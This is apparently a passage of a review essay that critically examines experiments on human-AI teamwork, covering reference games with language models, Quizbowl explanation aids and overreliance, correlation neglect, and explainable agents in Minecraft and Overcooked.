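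People may use answers better than that questioner did, and a caption narrows the choice less when the photographs are similar. But the caption and answers together didn't help people much. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that the mixed teams did about 25% better than random guessing, which suggests a random guesser would have needed about nine guesses. The teams therefore saved roughly two guesses, and some of that saving must have come from the caption. Asking some players to rank all the photographs before their first question would have shown how much the answers added.

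The table also shows that bots needed fewer guesses than people, which may partly reflect how the researchers built the pools rather than a better understanding of the AI. A bot predicts the secret picture's visual features as a list of numbers and ranks the pictures by how close they are to its prediction. The researchers had drawn the other pictures from spheres centered on the secret one in a space of such features. Even a poor prediction will therefore tend to be closer to the secret picture than to those scattered around it, which helped the bots but not the people.

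### Learning a code that agents invented

The AI in GuessWhich answered in English. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) instead had people learn messages that agents had invented in self-play (*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*). In their first game, a child is lost on a grid, and a parent who can see only nearby squares has 20 steps to find the child. The child can send one message from a small fixed set.

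The agents had learned nine messages, each standing for a patch of the grid. Each message was a list of numbers, and messages with similar numbers tended to stand for neighboring patches. For comparison, the researchers used "one-hot" messages, strings of bits in which exactly one bit is 1. Any two of these differ by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal which patches are close together.

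People saw the messages as numbered buttons laid out on a plane. For the agents' learned messages, similar messages sat close together, so the layout worked as a rough map. For the one-hot messages, the researchers kept the same layout but shuffled which button meant what. This is like comparing real and random highlights in the hotel-review experiment, but a player who expects the layout to mean something may do worse with shuffled buttons than with no layout at all. The difference between the two conditions could therefore include some harm from the shuffling as well as help from the map.

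Seventy-six people remained after exclusions, and each played 20 trials as the child and 20 as the parent. The parent took an average of 12.74 steps with the map-like messages and 13.64 with the shuffled ones (*p* = 0.017). Most of the gain came when the person was the child and sent the message (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and read the message, the difference was not significant; the overall averages imply about 12.4 steps against 12.7.

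Karten and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people and agents respond differently to misleading messages. A human parent keeps exploring, whereas the agent does what it was told. A person can therefore find the child without understanding the message, but an agent that receives the wrong message is likely to fail. This made the game a better test of the person's knowledge when the agent had to depend on it, so the results don't necessarily show that the layout helped people speak the code but not understand it.

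The evidence that people learned the code is indirect. Children chose messages faster as the trials went on, especially with the map-like messages, but the team's performance showed no clear learning effect. The children could have sped up partly because they got used to the buttons. Asking players which patch a given button stood for would have tested their knowledge directly.

In a second experiment, each of 126 people drove one car through a junction with five to nine agents, and no driver could see the other cars. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles at the squares where a car might be, so people didn't have to learn the code. The agents came from three training runs with different limits on how often they could send a message.

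| How often agents may send messages | Success with only agents | Success of the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 95.9% | 74.6% |
| Half the time | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| 30% of the time | 93.1% | 79.1% |

Agents did slightly better with each other when they could send messages constantly, while people did better when the agents sent fewer. People reacted fastest in the middle condition, taking 0.98 seconds, compared with 1.12 with constant messages and 1.16 with the fewest. Constant messages may have overloaded them, although every triangle had the same meaning in all three conditions. The agents' driving may have differed too, since each group had trained separately. The reported significance (*p* = 0.026) is somewhat too favorable, because the test treated 2,408 trials as independent even though each person drove about twenty of them.

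### People and current language models

Language models already speak English, so people might understand them as well as other models do. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One player described a figure and the other tried to find it among ten. After each turn, they learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. They went through the ten figures five times. The researchers did not tell the 109 participants whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

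| Pair | Correct in the first block of ten | Correct in the last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | fell from 58 to 56 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

People playing with each other mostly compared the figures to something familiar, such as an ice skater, and their descriptions quickly got shorter. GPT-5 gave long descriptions of triangles and angles. Most speakers were more likely to reuse wording that had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself but showed no clear sign of it when describing figures to a person.

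In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions then looked much like a person's, and 59% of its partners thought it was a person. It also began to reuse descriptions that had worked. Accuracy in the mixed pairs rose a little (*p* = 0.04) but stayed far below that of two people, while two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were both brief and very accurate. So the length and style of the messages explain only a small part of the gap. The researchers suspect that partners need to see the figures in similar ways from the start, as two copies of one model do.

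Because the players swapped roles, those scores combine how well people understood GPT-5 with how well GPT-5 understood people. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the roles fixed. The describer saw 12 photographs of baskets in a set order. The matcher had the same photographs plus a few extras, and had to put the 12 in the describer's order. The two could chat freely, and they repeated the task four times with the order changed. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2.

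Pairs of people started at 80% correct and ended above 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. Two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, first-round accuracy was the lowest of any combination, and the pairs didn't improve despite a lot of typing.

Some of the collapse had little to do with understanding. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher who understood every word would put the right basket in the wrong place, which counted as an error. Zeng and colleagues also saw people ask for clarification, apparently decide their partner was no help, and stop asking. A low team score can therefore come from a speaker who has lost track of the task or a listener who has given up, and explaining the words better would change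 little in either case.

A follow-up without people helps explain why the copies of GPT-5 improved with practice while those of GPT-5.2 got worse. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 had kept the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, on the grounds that a person could no longer see them either, although a person can remember a picture. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) gave the models the earlier pictures as well and ran 40 sessions with pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Accuracy was now high throughout, so the missing pictures may have caused part of the earlier decline. When told only to be informative but concise, the models stayed wordy. Explicit instructions to shorten their descriptions cut the word count by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5.

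The word game Codenames works similarly. One player gives a one-word clue, and a teammate has to find the team's words among the 25 on the table. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) used teams of programs. *Strategy and structure in Codenames* compared how people and GPT-4 play. People and GPT-4 both relied on how closely pairs of words are related, but they had different concepts of the words. That could make GPT-4's clues harder for a person to interpret than for another copy of GPT-4. Testing this would require scoring mixed teams as well as comparing styles of play.

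In both picture games, people paired with a model did worse than copies of the model paired with each other, but most of the gap developed over repeated rounds. In the first block of tangrams, mixed pairs scored 54% and copies of GPT-5 scored 56%. In the first round of baskets, people understood GPT-5.2's descriptions about as well as another person's. A dictionary of the model's words would probably have helped little at that stage. The copies then settled on shared descriptions, or at least lost accuracy more slowly, and the mixed pairs fell behind.

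Different models don't necessarily understand each other either. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ranged from 8% to 63% across rounds, and pairs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50%. They ran each pairing only once or twice, but the results suggest that it helps more for partners to be copies of the same model than for both to be AI models. Newer models may do better with people, and training can help. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, who trained models to be understood and to keep their messages short. Those models formed conventions with human listeners, though the model always did the describing.

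## Quizbowl with a computer teammate: relying on an explanation and understanding it

In the tangram and basket games, a person who didn't understand the AI's description had little other information to use. In Quizbowl, the computer teammate proposes an answer, and the person can score just by accepting it. A better score may therefore mean that the person understood the computer better, or only that they accepted its answers more often.

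A Quizbowl question is a series of clues to one answer, with the hardest clues first. The words appear one at a time, and a player can buzz at any point to stop the question and answer it. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong early answer loses 5. Waiting makes the question easier but gives opponents time to buzz first, so players have to judge how sure they are.

In Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment, the person decided when to buzz and what to answer, and the computer updated its suggestions every four words. The computer was essentially a search engine. It compared the words shown so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, found the closest match, and gave that document's subject as its guess.

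Players could see up to three aids. The first was a list of the computer's ten best guesses with their scores. The scores weren't probabilities, but a large gap between the top two usually meant that the first guess was the clear favorite. The second aid, the evidence, showed passages from the best-matching documents. The third highlighted the words in the question that matched those passages, and highlighted the matching words in the passages too when the evidence was shown.

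Feng and Boyd-Graber chose a linear model over a neural network because methods for explaining a neural network's answers only approximate what it computes. In a linear model, each matching word adds its own amount to a document's score, so they could see which words and documents had produced a guess. Because the aids were faithful by construction, they only had to test whether the aids were useful.

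### What experts and novices gained

Each aid could be on or off, giving eight combinations. For every question, a program randomly chose each player's combination, favoring those the player had seen least. Because players differ greatly in skill, this design compares each player's results with their own under other combinations. The 160 questions were new, so no player could have seen them before.

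Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 novices through a site for paid online tasks. The experts competed against each other, while the novices played without opponents. After removing people who answered very few questions, the researchers analyzed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

They then fitted a regression to each group, which has roughly this form:

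chance of a correct answer = baseline + aids shown + player's skill + question's difficulty + circumstances of the buzz

The circumstances included how much of the question had appeared and, for experts, how strong the competition was. Each combination of aids had its own coefficient, so the researchers could see whether the effect of two aids together was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

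Highlights were the most useful single aid for experts, and evidence was the most useful for novices. Experts benefited further from seeing both, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that highlights suit a fast game because players can keep their eyes on the question.

The aids also changed when people buzzed. Novices buzzed much later than experts without the aids, but at about the same point with them, though less accurately. They got more questions right early, but they also made early mistakes by following the computer. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and were worse than experts at telling good help from bad. Experts did not buzz significantly more aggressively with the aids, but they too gave more correct answers early. Some of this contrast may come from the competition, which only the experts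 faced.

The regression compares answers given at the same point in a question, but the aids affected when people buzzed. A novice who buzzes halfway through with highlights may be less sure of the answer than one who buzzes there without help, so the two are not quite comparable.

In the baseline condition, all three aids were off, so players saw nothing from the computer, not even its guess. A gain over this baseline therefore includes the benefit of simply having a knowledgeable teammate. Comparing guesses alone with guesses plus highlights comes closer to measuring the explanation's effect.

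Even a clear gain from an aid can be hard to interpret. One question described an essay whose author refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War. The evidence was a passage saying that Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax because he opposed that war. Three experts who saw the passage correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half the question had appeared. Without it, the earliest correct answer came after 72% of the question had appeared.

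The passage may have convinced these players that the computer's guess was sound. But it also named Thoreau, so they could have used it as an encyclopedia entry, without thinking about the computer. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a player's improvement came from using an aid, and they propose eye tracking to find out what players looked at.

In another case, the computer's explanation faithfully showed the evidence for its guess but failed to help the players. The question mentioned a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem", and the computer correctly guessed Copernicus. Its evidence was a sentence saying that the "Ad Lectorem" preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and gave a different answer, which Feng and Boyd-Graber blame on the confusing "not". The search engine had matched words,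 so the "not" had little to do with its guess. A player who understood this could have focused on the rare title that appeared in both the question and the evidence.

### How following the computer can raise the score

Suppose a computer answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A person working alone gets half of those 80 right and half of the other 20. When the person rejects the computer's answer, they give their own. The table shows what happens if an explanation changes how often they accept the computer's answers.

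| How the person uses the computer | Correct when the computer is right (80 questions) | Correct when the computer is wrong (20 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: accepts half of its answers | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Persuasive explanation: accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Informative explanation: accepts 75% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 70 | 7 | 77 |

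Both explanations raise the score by 12 points. With the persuasive one, the person is no better at recognizing the computer's mistakes and now accepts nearly all of them. With the informative one, the person catches more mistakes than before. This difference appears in the separate columns but not in the total. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) criticizes team accuracy as a measure for the same reason.

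If a person accepts a fixed share *a* of the computer's answers without regard to which are right, the team's accuracy is

*a* × (computer's accuracy) + (1 − *a*) × (person's accuracy)

Accepting more of the computer's answers raises the score whenever the computer is the better player. If the computer in the example answered only 40 questions correctly, and people used the explanations as before, the persuasive explanation would lower the score from 45 to 41, while the informative one would raise it to 56.

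Someone who accepts more answers because they have noticed that the computer is usually right understands how good it is overall, but not when it is likely to fail.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern like that of the persuasive explanation in an experiment with 257 medical students. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, as it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. With those proportions, overall accuracy would rise unless explanations lowered accuracy by more than 17 points when the AI was wrong. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could miss a large loss in the cases where the doctor's judgment matters most.

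### Teams that beat both their members

The formula also suggests a stricter test, which is whether the team beats its better member working alone. Because the formula is a weighted average, a team can't do this if the person accepts answers indiscriminately. If the team succeeds, the person must have been choosing between the answers with some skill.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for this in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In those for which they tabulated full figures, the AI alone did better than the team. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone scored 51%, the team 75% and the AI 87%. The same comparison was not possible for the Quizbowl study, because Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report how well the computer did alone on the 160 questions. They did mention that similar systems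 had beaten top trivia players, so accepting the computer's guesses may often have been a good strategy.

Bansal and colleagues then ran their own experiments with an AI about as accurate as its users. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were favorable, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. For the reviews, workers earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

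Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or a persuasive phrase. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers wrote using a preparation book.

On every task, the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence 89%. People who also saw which words the recommendation was based on scored 88%, and no form of explanation significantly improved on showing just the recommendation and confidence. So a team can pass the stricter test of beating both its members without any explanation. Some participants said they accepted advice only above a certain confidence level, while others said they turned to the AI only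 when they were unsure themselves.

On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's preferred answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also explaining the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its uncertain recommendations less often, but the team's accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't help much if the person can't find a better one.

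*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite on explanations, is also relevant to these comparisons. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

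| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 |
| Team against its better member, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| Team against its better member, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI's help, but on average the team did worse than its stronger member would have done alone. The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, because the studies it compares differed in many other ways. The studies in the meta-analysis also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have used anything like today's language models.

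Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They compare two of the three tasks in a study where the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still below the AI alone. People alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and with the AI they reached 90%, which was better than either alone. The Quizbowl experts' advantage over the novices fits this idea.

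### Counting the same clue twice

People can also misjudge an AI's answer because they don't notice that it rests on evidence they already have. Suppose a Quizbowl player has five equally reliable clues, two pointing to Thoreau and three to Emerson. The computer suggests Thoreau, using only the two clues that point to him. If the player counts this suggestion as two more clues, the total becomes four to three for Thoreau, and they change their answer without learning anything new.

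Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake, which they call *correlation neglect*. In the model, the person and the AI each have clues, some of which they may share. A person who overlooks this adds the AI's evidence to their own as if it were all new.

Suppose a person using ten equally informative clues is right 76.0% of the time. By Kong and colleagues' formula, an AI with three new clues raises this to 79.0%. If the AI's three clues are among the person's ten, double counting lowers it to 74.8%. If the AI has only one of the ten, the person's accuracy falls to 75.2%. The AI with three clues is more capable but a worse teammate here, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

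Trusting the AI less can offset the mistake. If the person gives the AI's three repeated clues only a quarter of their proper weight, accuracy falls by a tenth of a point, to 75.9%. An explanation that raised the person's trust would then lower the score, even if the explanation were true.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people who had answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. In a simulation, correcting this added 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama model. The experiment is much better evidence of undertrust than of double counting, because the data had too little overlap to estimate well whether people double counted. MIT's press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI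 and humans team up effectively*, nevertheless presents double counting as a key finding.

A more recent Quizbowl tournament offers some evidence that people are too impressed by agreement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with 16 AI agents, mostly built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded the players' first and final answers, so they could see when the AI had changed the players' minds and whether the change was for the better.

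The mixed teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone. Players were more likely to miss a correct suggestion (3.9% of opportunities) than to let the AI mislead them (1.7%). However, when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, players failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Double counting could have the same effect if the same clue had misled both the players and the AI, and the players treated the AI's agreement as independent evidence.

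Highlights like those in the first Quizbowl study could help with this problem. They mark the words behind a guess, so a player can see whether the computer has used something new to the player. The highlights might then improve the score by making the player less impressed with the computer's answer.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations may do more good when people can check them. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy on book reviews by 5% when the AI was wrong, so it didn't always make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People could easily spot most of the mistakes on that task on their own, so they may have learned to read the reviews carefully instead of trusting the AI.

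*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks that differ in how easily people can check a written explanation. People completed a pattern of abstract figures in one task and answered LSAT questions in the other. Depending on the condition, they saw the AI's answer alone, with its estimated probabilities, or with a written explanation.

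On the visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues report that no added information significantly improved on showing the AI's answer alone. People in this sample were most accurate when shown probabilities, but that result can't be generalized beyond the sample. In their discussion, Cohen and colleagues are less cautious and still describe explanations as worse than probabilities on this task.

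On the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations written by a language model did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. People did not beat the AI in any other condition, even with explanations written by experts. Copying all the AI's answers would have given them 60%, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues argue that the model's explanations set out the logic in steps, which people could check without working out the whole argument themselves. With the visual puzzles, people first had to turn sentences back into shapes.

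The LSAT result is good evidence that an explanation can do more than persuade, but it doesn't show what people understood. A clear argument may help someone solve the logic problem without helping them learn how the AI works or where else it will fail. Similarly, the passage on Thoreau may have helped people answer the question rather than understand the computer. Even with the best explanations, people accepted correct answers more reliably than they caught wrong ones.

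Work outside games gives the reply some further support. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier research which found that whether people can verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they are given an explanation. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked legal requirements with an AI's help generally outperformed both people and the AI working alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. But that experiment compared help with no help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

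In the later Quizbowl tournament, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players can check such an explanation against the question in front of them. But the agents wrote their own explanations, and the ones that cited clues may also have given better answers. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

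## Building a house in Minecraft with a partner that shows its rules

A Quizbowl player can score by copying the computer's answer, but a person building a house while an AI partner gathers materials has no answer to copy and has to plan around what the partner will do. Knowing the partner's rules should therefore help. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using Minecraft, a video game about collecting materials and building with them. In one experiment they measured what people learned from an explanation, and in another they measured how fast people built with the same explanation.

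### Two small decision trees

A person and an AI agent had to build a four-level house from nearly 90 pieces, such as planks, stone blocks and stairs, as quickly as possible. Both could gather materials, but only the person could build. The agent left its spare wood and stone in a chest for the person to use. The two could not talk, but the person's screen also showed the agent's view.

The agent chose its actions with two decision trees, which are branching yes-or-no questions that lead to a conclusion. It used one tree to guess what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the other to choose its next job, based on that guess and facts about the game, such as how much wood was available. Each tree had only four possible conclusions, and the tree for choosing jobs changed as the house went up.

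Paleja and colleagues wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot with 30 people to make the agent highly cooperative. Because these trees controlled the agent, showing them to the person explained its behavior faithfully.

The experiments compared three displays. The first gave no explanation, and the second showed each decision tree's current conclusion as a short status phrase, such as "Human is Building" or "Chop Birch Wood". The third and most detailed showed the full trees and highlighted the branch in use.

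### Pausing the game to ask questions

To find out what people learned, Paleja and colleagues used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which interrupts a task to ask questions about it. They had 48 people watch about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, play stopped for nine multiple-choice questions, three of each kind in the table. The results are relative to a condition with no explanation.

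| Subject of the question | Example | Status phrases | Full trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| How the agent decides | Does it matter to the agent whether the person is mining? | Better (*p* < 0.05) | Better (*p* < 0.001) |
| What comes next | What will the agent do after this job? | No significant difference | Better (*p* < 0.05) |

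The displays probably made no difference on the first kind of question because people could already see both players' views of the game. The trees also did better than the phrases on questions about how the agent decides (*p* < 0.05).

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. Of the 38 measures they found, the pause test had the most extensive evidence of validity. They recommend it as current best practice, despite concerns about how practical it is.

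In the Minecraft version, the trees contained the answers to many of the questions. Someone who had just seen a branch about pickaxes could remember that pickaxes mattered without being able to use that knowledge while building. Predicting the agent's next job takes more thought, but a viewer who remembered the tree well could still do it. The viewers also only had to watch and read. Paleja and colleagues left the test out of their building experiment because interruptions can distract people and make them perform worse.

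### Faster novices and slower experts

For the building experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each person first built the house alone, then built it three times with the agent, once with each display in random order. The researchers told them that these were three different agents, but all three followed the same rules. Half the participants got explanations of both trees, and the other half only of the tree that chose the agent's jobs. Before using the tree display, participants answered questions that tested whether they could read a tree.

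The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". Novices finished significantly faster with status phrases than with either trees or no explanation. Trees did not significantly help them. Experts were slower with explanations than without (*p* < 0.05). Experts who got explanations of both trees were also slower than those who got only one (*p* < 0.05).

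Viewers learned the most from the trees, but the trees made neither novice nor expert builders significantly faster. Novices did best with the phrases, which had taught viewers less, and experts did best with no display. People still rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed its trees than when it showed nothing, although its rules were the same.

### Did reading take too much attention?

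Paleja and colleagues think the explanations drew attention away from building. A novice could read a short phrase quickly and learn something useful, while a tree took too long to read. Experts probably knew roughly what a cooperative partner would do, so they spent time reading and learned little. This would also explain why explanations of both trees slowed them more than an explanation of one.

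However, people reported about the same workload with every display. A questionnaire about a whole building session could miss short moments of overload. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) raise this possibility about their own results in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*. In their game, a person walked to a workstation while an agent tried to work out which one and fetch the right tool. Some of the 279 participants could see which workstations the agent still considered possible. Seeing them made no significant difference to the number of moves (*p* = 0.97), the time taken (*p* = 0.93) or the workload people reported (*p* = 0.24). The score counted moves, so players could stop to read without losing points, but they didn't take significantly longer, which suggests that an extra display doesn't always slow people down.

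Experts may also have slowed down because they were using the explanation. Someone who knows the agent responds to their actions might stop building to steer it or test its rules. Recording where people looked and what they did next would help distinguish this from distraction.

The experts' result is also uncertain. Paleja and colleagues split the participants into groups after seeing their building times, which gave them more chances to find an effect. Each person used all three displays, so the split alone wouldn't favor one of them, but the groups were small and the slowdown only just reached significance. The test also combined phrases and trees, so it doesn't show which slowed the experts.

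Paleja and colleagues designed the agent to be helpful, told people everything it could do, and let them watch its screen, so people had little to gain from also knowing its rules. An explanation might be worth much more with a partner that often got in the way.

### Status phrases from a partner that learned to play

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) object in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* that the Minecraft agent followed handwritten rules and was more of an assistant than an equal partner. They tried status phrases with an agent that had learned to play Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. One of the agent's networks chose a small job, such as fetching an onion, and others carried it out. A program turned the chosen job into a message only when this seemed useful, such as when the person was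 in the way.

Of the 38 participants, 14 got no messages, 14 read them and 10 heard them spoken. Over four rounds, teams with messages averaged 114 points and teams without them 125 (*p* = 0.14). Teams with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6 (*p* = 0.09), which Fernandes and Sardinha take as a hint that explanations help people adapt. Judging by these figures, though, the teams with messages started about 18 points behind and were still about 4 behind in the last round. The messages may have distracted people until they got used to them. With so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

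Status phrases were also less informative in Overcooked. The Minecraft agent finished each job before choosing another, so a person who read its current job also knew what it would be doing for a while. The Overcooked agent chose again at every step, so a message that was true when it appeared could be out of date a moment later. One participant noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and started watching its actions instead. Another didn't notice the written messages until the last round.

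People who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. The low rating for speech was statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that people took spoken messages as commitments, which the agent then broke, though they acknowledge the quality of the computer voice may also have mattered. Either way, a faithful report of the agent's current choice can give people false expectations if that choice doesn't last. The experiment didn't include a comprehension probe, which could have shown whether this happened.

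### Testing understanding and teamwork in the same people

In the Minecraft experiments, one group answered the questions and another built the houses. The novices who built no faster with the trees may have understood them without benefiting, or they may have been too busy to read them. To find out which, researchers need to measure both understanding and team score in the same people.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 66 people who supervised two self-driving vehicles in a simulated search. The vehicles sometimes needed a person to take over the driving or correct their mistakes. Between two missions, each person reviewed the first one with an experimenter. Some saw a replay that used colors to mark hazards and show when each vehicle was driving itself, some saw a plain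 recording, and some only heard a description.

Both missions paused five times for questions about what each vehicle was doing, why, and what would come next. Among people whose awareness was below average in the first mission, it improved most with the colored replay. Teams performed better in the second mission after any of the three reviews, with no significant difference between them. For these people, too, the explanation that most improved understanding didn't make teams perform better. One reason may be that the experimenter told everyone what they should have done, which could have improved their performance without a deeper understanding of the vehicles.

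Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared two ways of getting to know a partner. In their game, a person and an agent each flew an aircraft to identify targets on a map. To identify a target's weapons, an aircraft had to fly within their range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage. Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent's rules, strengths and weaknesses, another 20 played a practice round with the agent, and 20 did neither. After four scored rounds, participants took a short quiz on what the agent would do in three situations.

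| Preparation | Average score per round | Quiz score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Read the description | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 1.84 |

The three groups' game scores were about equal, and their quiz scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.37). But the quiz had only three questions, and everyone took it after watching the agent for four rounds, so it could easily have missed an early advantage.

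The preparation did change how people played. Those who had read about the agent or practiced with it sent it after the weapons sooner, while the others began to do so in later rounds. The readers often left all the dangerous work to the agent, a strategy that typically earned about 1,300 points. But the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time on its own, so these players missed the bonus for finishing early. The best players got the bonus by taking some of the risk themselves. Readers had learned something true and useful about their partner, but many relied on it too much, and the average score doesn't show either effect.

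### Letting people edit the partner's rules

People can do more with a readable policy if they can also change it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), people could rewrite their partner's decision tree between rounds of Overcooked. The agent learned a large tree in training, and a program then removed redundant and unreachable branches. This reduced the tree to two possible conclusions in one kitchen and three in another without changing the agent's behavior. An on-screen editor let people add or remove questions, choose which actions followed and set each action's probability.

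Fifty people took part, ten in each of these conditions. They played four rounds in each kitchen.

| Condition | Could people see the rules? | What changed between rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Yes | The person could rewrite the tree |
| Retraining | Yes | The agent trained for five minutes, using the person's recent play |
| Reading only | Yes | Nothing |
| Hidden tree | No | Nothing |
| Neural network | No | Nothing |

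The neural network had trained with many different partners and was a better player from the start. In one kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other, people's best scores were significantly higher with the neural network than with any version of the tree, and editing the tree gave no significant advantage.

In the other kitchen, players could work separately but earned more for soups that combined ingredients. People who edited the tree reached higher scores than those who only read it (*p* < 0.05). Scores rose significantly over the four rounds with editing and with retraining, but not in the other conditions. The neural network again did better than the trees that people couldn't edit, but its advantage over the edited trees was not significant.

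The cleanest test of the explanation compares the people who could only read the tree with those who couldn't see it, because both groups had the same partner. Seeing the tree brought no detectable benefit, but with ten people in each group, this is weak evidence that it didn't help at all. Someone who has already played a round with the agent also has little to learn from a tree with two or three conclusions.

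The gain from editing is harder to interpret because editing changed the partner as well as what the person knew. Someone might improve the tree because they understood it, or by trying changes until one worked. If newcomers who had never seen the edited tree did just as well with that partner, the gain would have come from its new rules rather than from the understanding of the person who edited it. Some understanding probably helped, since people familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Usability scores for the editing tool averaged 58, but individual ratings ranged from below 35 to above 75.

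The trees also played worse than the neural network. In the second kitchen, the tree-based agent averaged 171 points with its training partner, and the neural network averaged 295. Two programs following a simple handwritten plan for sharing ingredients scored 408. Paleja and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways to train readable agents.

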